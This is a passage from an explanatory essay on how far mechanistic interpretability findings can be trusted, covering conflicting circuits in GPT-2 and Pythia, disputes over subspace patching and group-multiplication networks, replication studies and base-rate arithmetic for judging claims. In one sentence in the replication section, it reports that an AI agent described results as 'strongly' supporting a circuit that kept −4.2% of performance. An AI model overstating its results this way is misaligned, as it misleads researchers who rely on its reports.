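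As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. However, the number fell as networks had to learn more logical functions at once, up to about four. This suggests that the problem is partly due to the simplicity of the task. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few chances to detect a wrong explanation. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two different places as two conflicting explanations, so the totals overstate how much the explanations conflict.

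Chen and colleagues found a similar problem in GPT-2, using a standard task in which the model should complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". After finding one circuit, they searched for another with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The first had 1,158 connections and the second 1,289, and each produced the right name every time with the rest of the network switched off. The two circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of their combined total, counting shared connections once.

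Both circuits work in isolation, but GPT-2 may not use both. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is switched off. In the latter case, the search found a small network inside GPT-2 that can do the task, but not necessarily the way GPT-2 normally does it.

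*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the best reason not to conclude that any explanation is as good as another. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of copying a word that had appeared earlier in a sequence, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. Circuits found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa, even though their connections differed. Those differences alone could easily have led someone to claim that the models copy rare words in a special way. In every model except the smallest, a core that most of the circuits shared achieved at least 99% of their performance.

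They also checked that their method could have found a real difference. They trained six small networks to use one of two rules depending on a cue, confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and found that the method could distinguish the two rules. The negative result for copying is therefore informative, although the method could have missed very small differences.

To claim that a set of connections is *the* circuit for a task, researchers now need strong evidence that no other set would work. But a claim about what the network computes can be true even if researchers disagree about the exact connections.

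### Two disputes from 2023

In *subspace patching*, researchers replace only the part of a component's activations that lies along one direction, hoping to change a single concept. Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) that this can also mislead, by activating a pathway that the network does not normally use.

Suppose a network has two internal numbers. The first is +1 for questions and −1 for statements, but no later layer uses it. The second controls the output but is 0 for every real input. The activations are (1, 0) for a question and (−1, 0) for a statement. A researcher takes a statement and patches in the value from a question along the diagonal direction, (1, 1). This adds 1 to both numbers and gives (0, 1). The output changes because the patch turned a difference in the first number into a change in the second, which never happens in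 normal use. The researcher could still mistake this for evidence of where the network stores the difference between questions and statements.

In 2024, Wu and colleagues defended the method that Makelov and colleagues had criticised. According to Méloux and colleagues' summary of the exchange, one argument Wu and colleagues made was that the explanations still let people predict and control the network. The two sides were partly defending different claims. The patch is a fair test of the claim that changing this direction changes the output, and that claim holds. To establish that the network uses this direction to do the task, researchers also need to show that the direction matters on ordinary inputs.

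The other dispute was about small networks trained to combine elements of a mathematical group. One example is the group of the 120 ways to reorder five objects, where doing two reorderings in a row has the same result as a single reordering. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued that the network converts each reordering into matrices, multiplies them, and reads the answer from the product.

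Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied networks trained on the same task and proposed a different algorithm. In their account, neurons track *cosets*, which are sets of related reorderings, such as all those that move the first object to third place. If one reordering moves the first object to second place and the next moves whatever is in second place to third, together they move the first object to third. Enough facts of this kind determine the answer, so the network doesn't need to multiply matrices.

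In 2024, another group found structure in such networks that both accounts had missed, and took steps towards combining the two accounts. The original claim about matrices is best rated "narrowed" because, as with the non-linear board in Othello-GPT, later researchers largely accepted the measurements but not the algorithm that the first group had inferred from them. These networks had a single hidden layer and performed a task that mathematicians understand completely, so similar mistakes about language models would not be surprising.

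### Replications of published circuits

The claim that mechanistic results replicate more often than explanations of game agents is hard to check, since nobody seems to have published an overall replication rate for circuits. Individual results are mixed. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work that found consistent circuits for the Mary-and-John task across Pythia models of different sizes. They also cite work in which the original GPT-2 circuit failed on some ordinary inputs, and they note that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are both sufficient and necessary.

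In their own experiments, they found a weakness in how researchers usually score circuits. Most studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those outside the circuit. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the circuit's own connections. A circuit can therefore get an excellent score partly because of connections that nobody has explained.

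Circuits built from sparse features have a similar weakness. An SAE never reproduces the activations perfectly, so researchers add the unexplained remainder back in. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that in one such method, removing this remainder severely disrupts the model. In another, the simplified model matches the original exactly on a given prompt only because the remainder supplies whatever the features miss, so the match is no evidence for the explanation.

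Some newer studies have better controls. *Query Circuits* (2025) compares its circuits with two baselines, random circuits and everything outside the circuit. On two sets of exam questions, both baselines scored about 0.1 to 0.2 rather than 0, so a score of 0.2 for a circuit would mean little. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes Hanna and Ameisen's study of whether language models plan rhymes. They set two conditions that could have refuted the claim: the planned word must be detectable inside the model before the model writes it, and the internal plan must affect which word the model writes.

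*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest failure rate for mechanistic research. AI agents reran the code behind 30 pieces of mechanistic research, and over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure. This is not a failure rate for claims. Only ten of the 30 were by people, and AI agents produced the rest. Many failures were errors in loading a model or missing software, and a project passed a check only if it passed in all three runs. Some problems were more serious, such as an AI agent's report that its results "strongly" supported a circuit that had kept −4.2% of the original performance.

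### From a base rate to a single claim

The evidence does not give a failure rate for mechanistic claims, so a rate from games can only be a starting point. The previous section's figure of 57% came from reading three case studies harshly and correcting for a tendency to test doubtful claims. If 57% of comparable claims are false, a new claim has a 43% chance of being true before anyone tests it, which is odds of 0.43/0.57, or about 0.75.

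Now suppose the claim passes a test that true claims pass 90% of the time and false claims pass 30% of the time. The odds become

0.75 × (0.90 / 0.30) = 2.26

using the unrounded starting odds. This is a probability of 2.26/3.26, or 69%. If false claims pass the test 70% of the time, the odds rise only to 0.97 and the probability to 49%. If false claims pass as often as true ones, the result changes nothing.

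The table shows the probability that a claim is true after it passes, if true claims pass 90% of the time:

| Test | 17% of claims false | 43% false | 57% false | 80% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 83% | 57% | 43% | 20% |
| False claims pass 70% of the time | 86% | 63% | 49% | 24% |
| False claims pass 30% of the time | 94% | 80% | 69% | 43% |
| False claims pass 5% of the time | 99% | 96% | 93% | 82% |

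If a claim passes a weak test, its chance of being true still depends mostly on the base rate, which nobody knows well, but a claim that passes a very strong test is probably true whichever base rate one starts from. Failing a stronger test also lowers the chance more. If a claim starts with a 43% chance of being true, failing the test with the 30% pass rate lowers that to 10%, while failing the test with the 70% pass rate lowers it to 20%.

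Null tests help estimate how often false claims pass. If an explanation passes on 30 of 100 random networks, false claims probably pass at least 30% of the time, since a wrong explanation of a trained network is usually a better guess than an explanation of random weights. For SAEs, a good description score barely changes how likely an explanation is to be true, because random models often score about as well as trained ones.

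This also settles much of the disagreement about applying the rate to mechanistic claims. The strongest argument against applying it is that mechanistic researchers intervene on the network and predict the result. That is a reason to count their experiments as strong tests, but also using those experiments to justify a lower starting failure rate would count them twice.

Several features of a claim should move the estimate:

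| Feature of the claim | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The authors said beforehand what would refute it | Raises | The two conditions for planned rhymes |
| The predicted intervention works and a random one does not | Raises | Steering Leela towards bolder moves |
| Another group tested the same network on new inputs | Raises | Look-ahead in puzzles that Leela fails |
| It is about what the network computes, not the exact connections | Raises | Copying in Pythia |
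| Random networks score about as well | Lowers | Descriptions of SAE latents |
| It says that one circuit is the only one | Lowers | The Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 |
| The score depends on parts that nobody has explained | Lowers | Circuits scored with extra connections |
| The intervention creates activations that real inputs never produce | Lowers | Subspace patching |

These features often occur together, so their effects can't simply be multiplied. Two independent tests with the 30% pass rate would raise the probability that a claim is true from 43% to 87%. But if the same group runs both tests on the same network with the same prompts, a mistake that lets a false claim pass the first will often let it pass the second. The probability could then be little higher than the 69% reached after one test.
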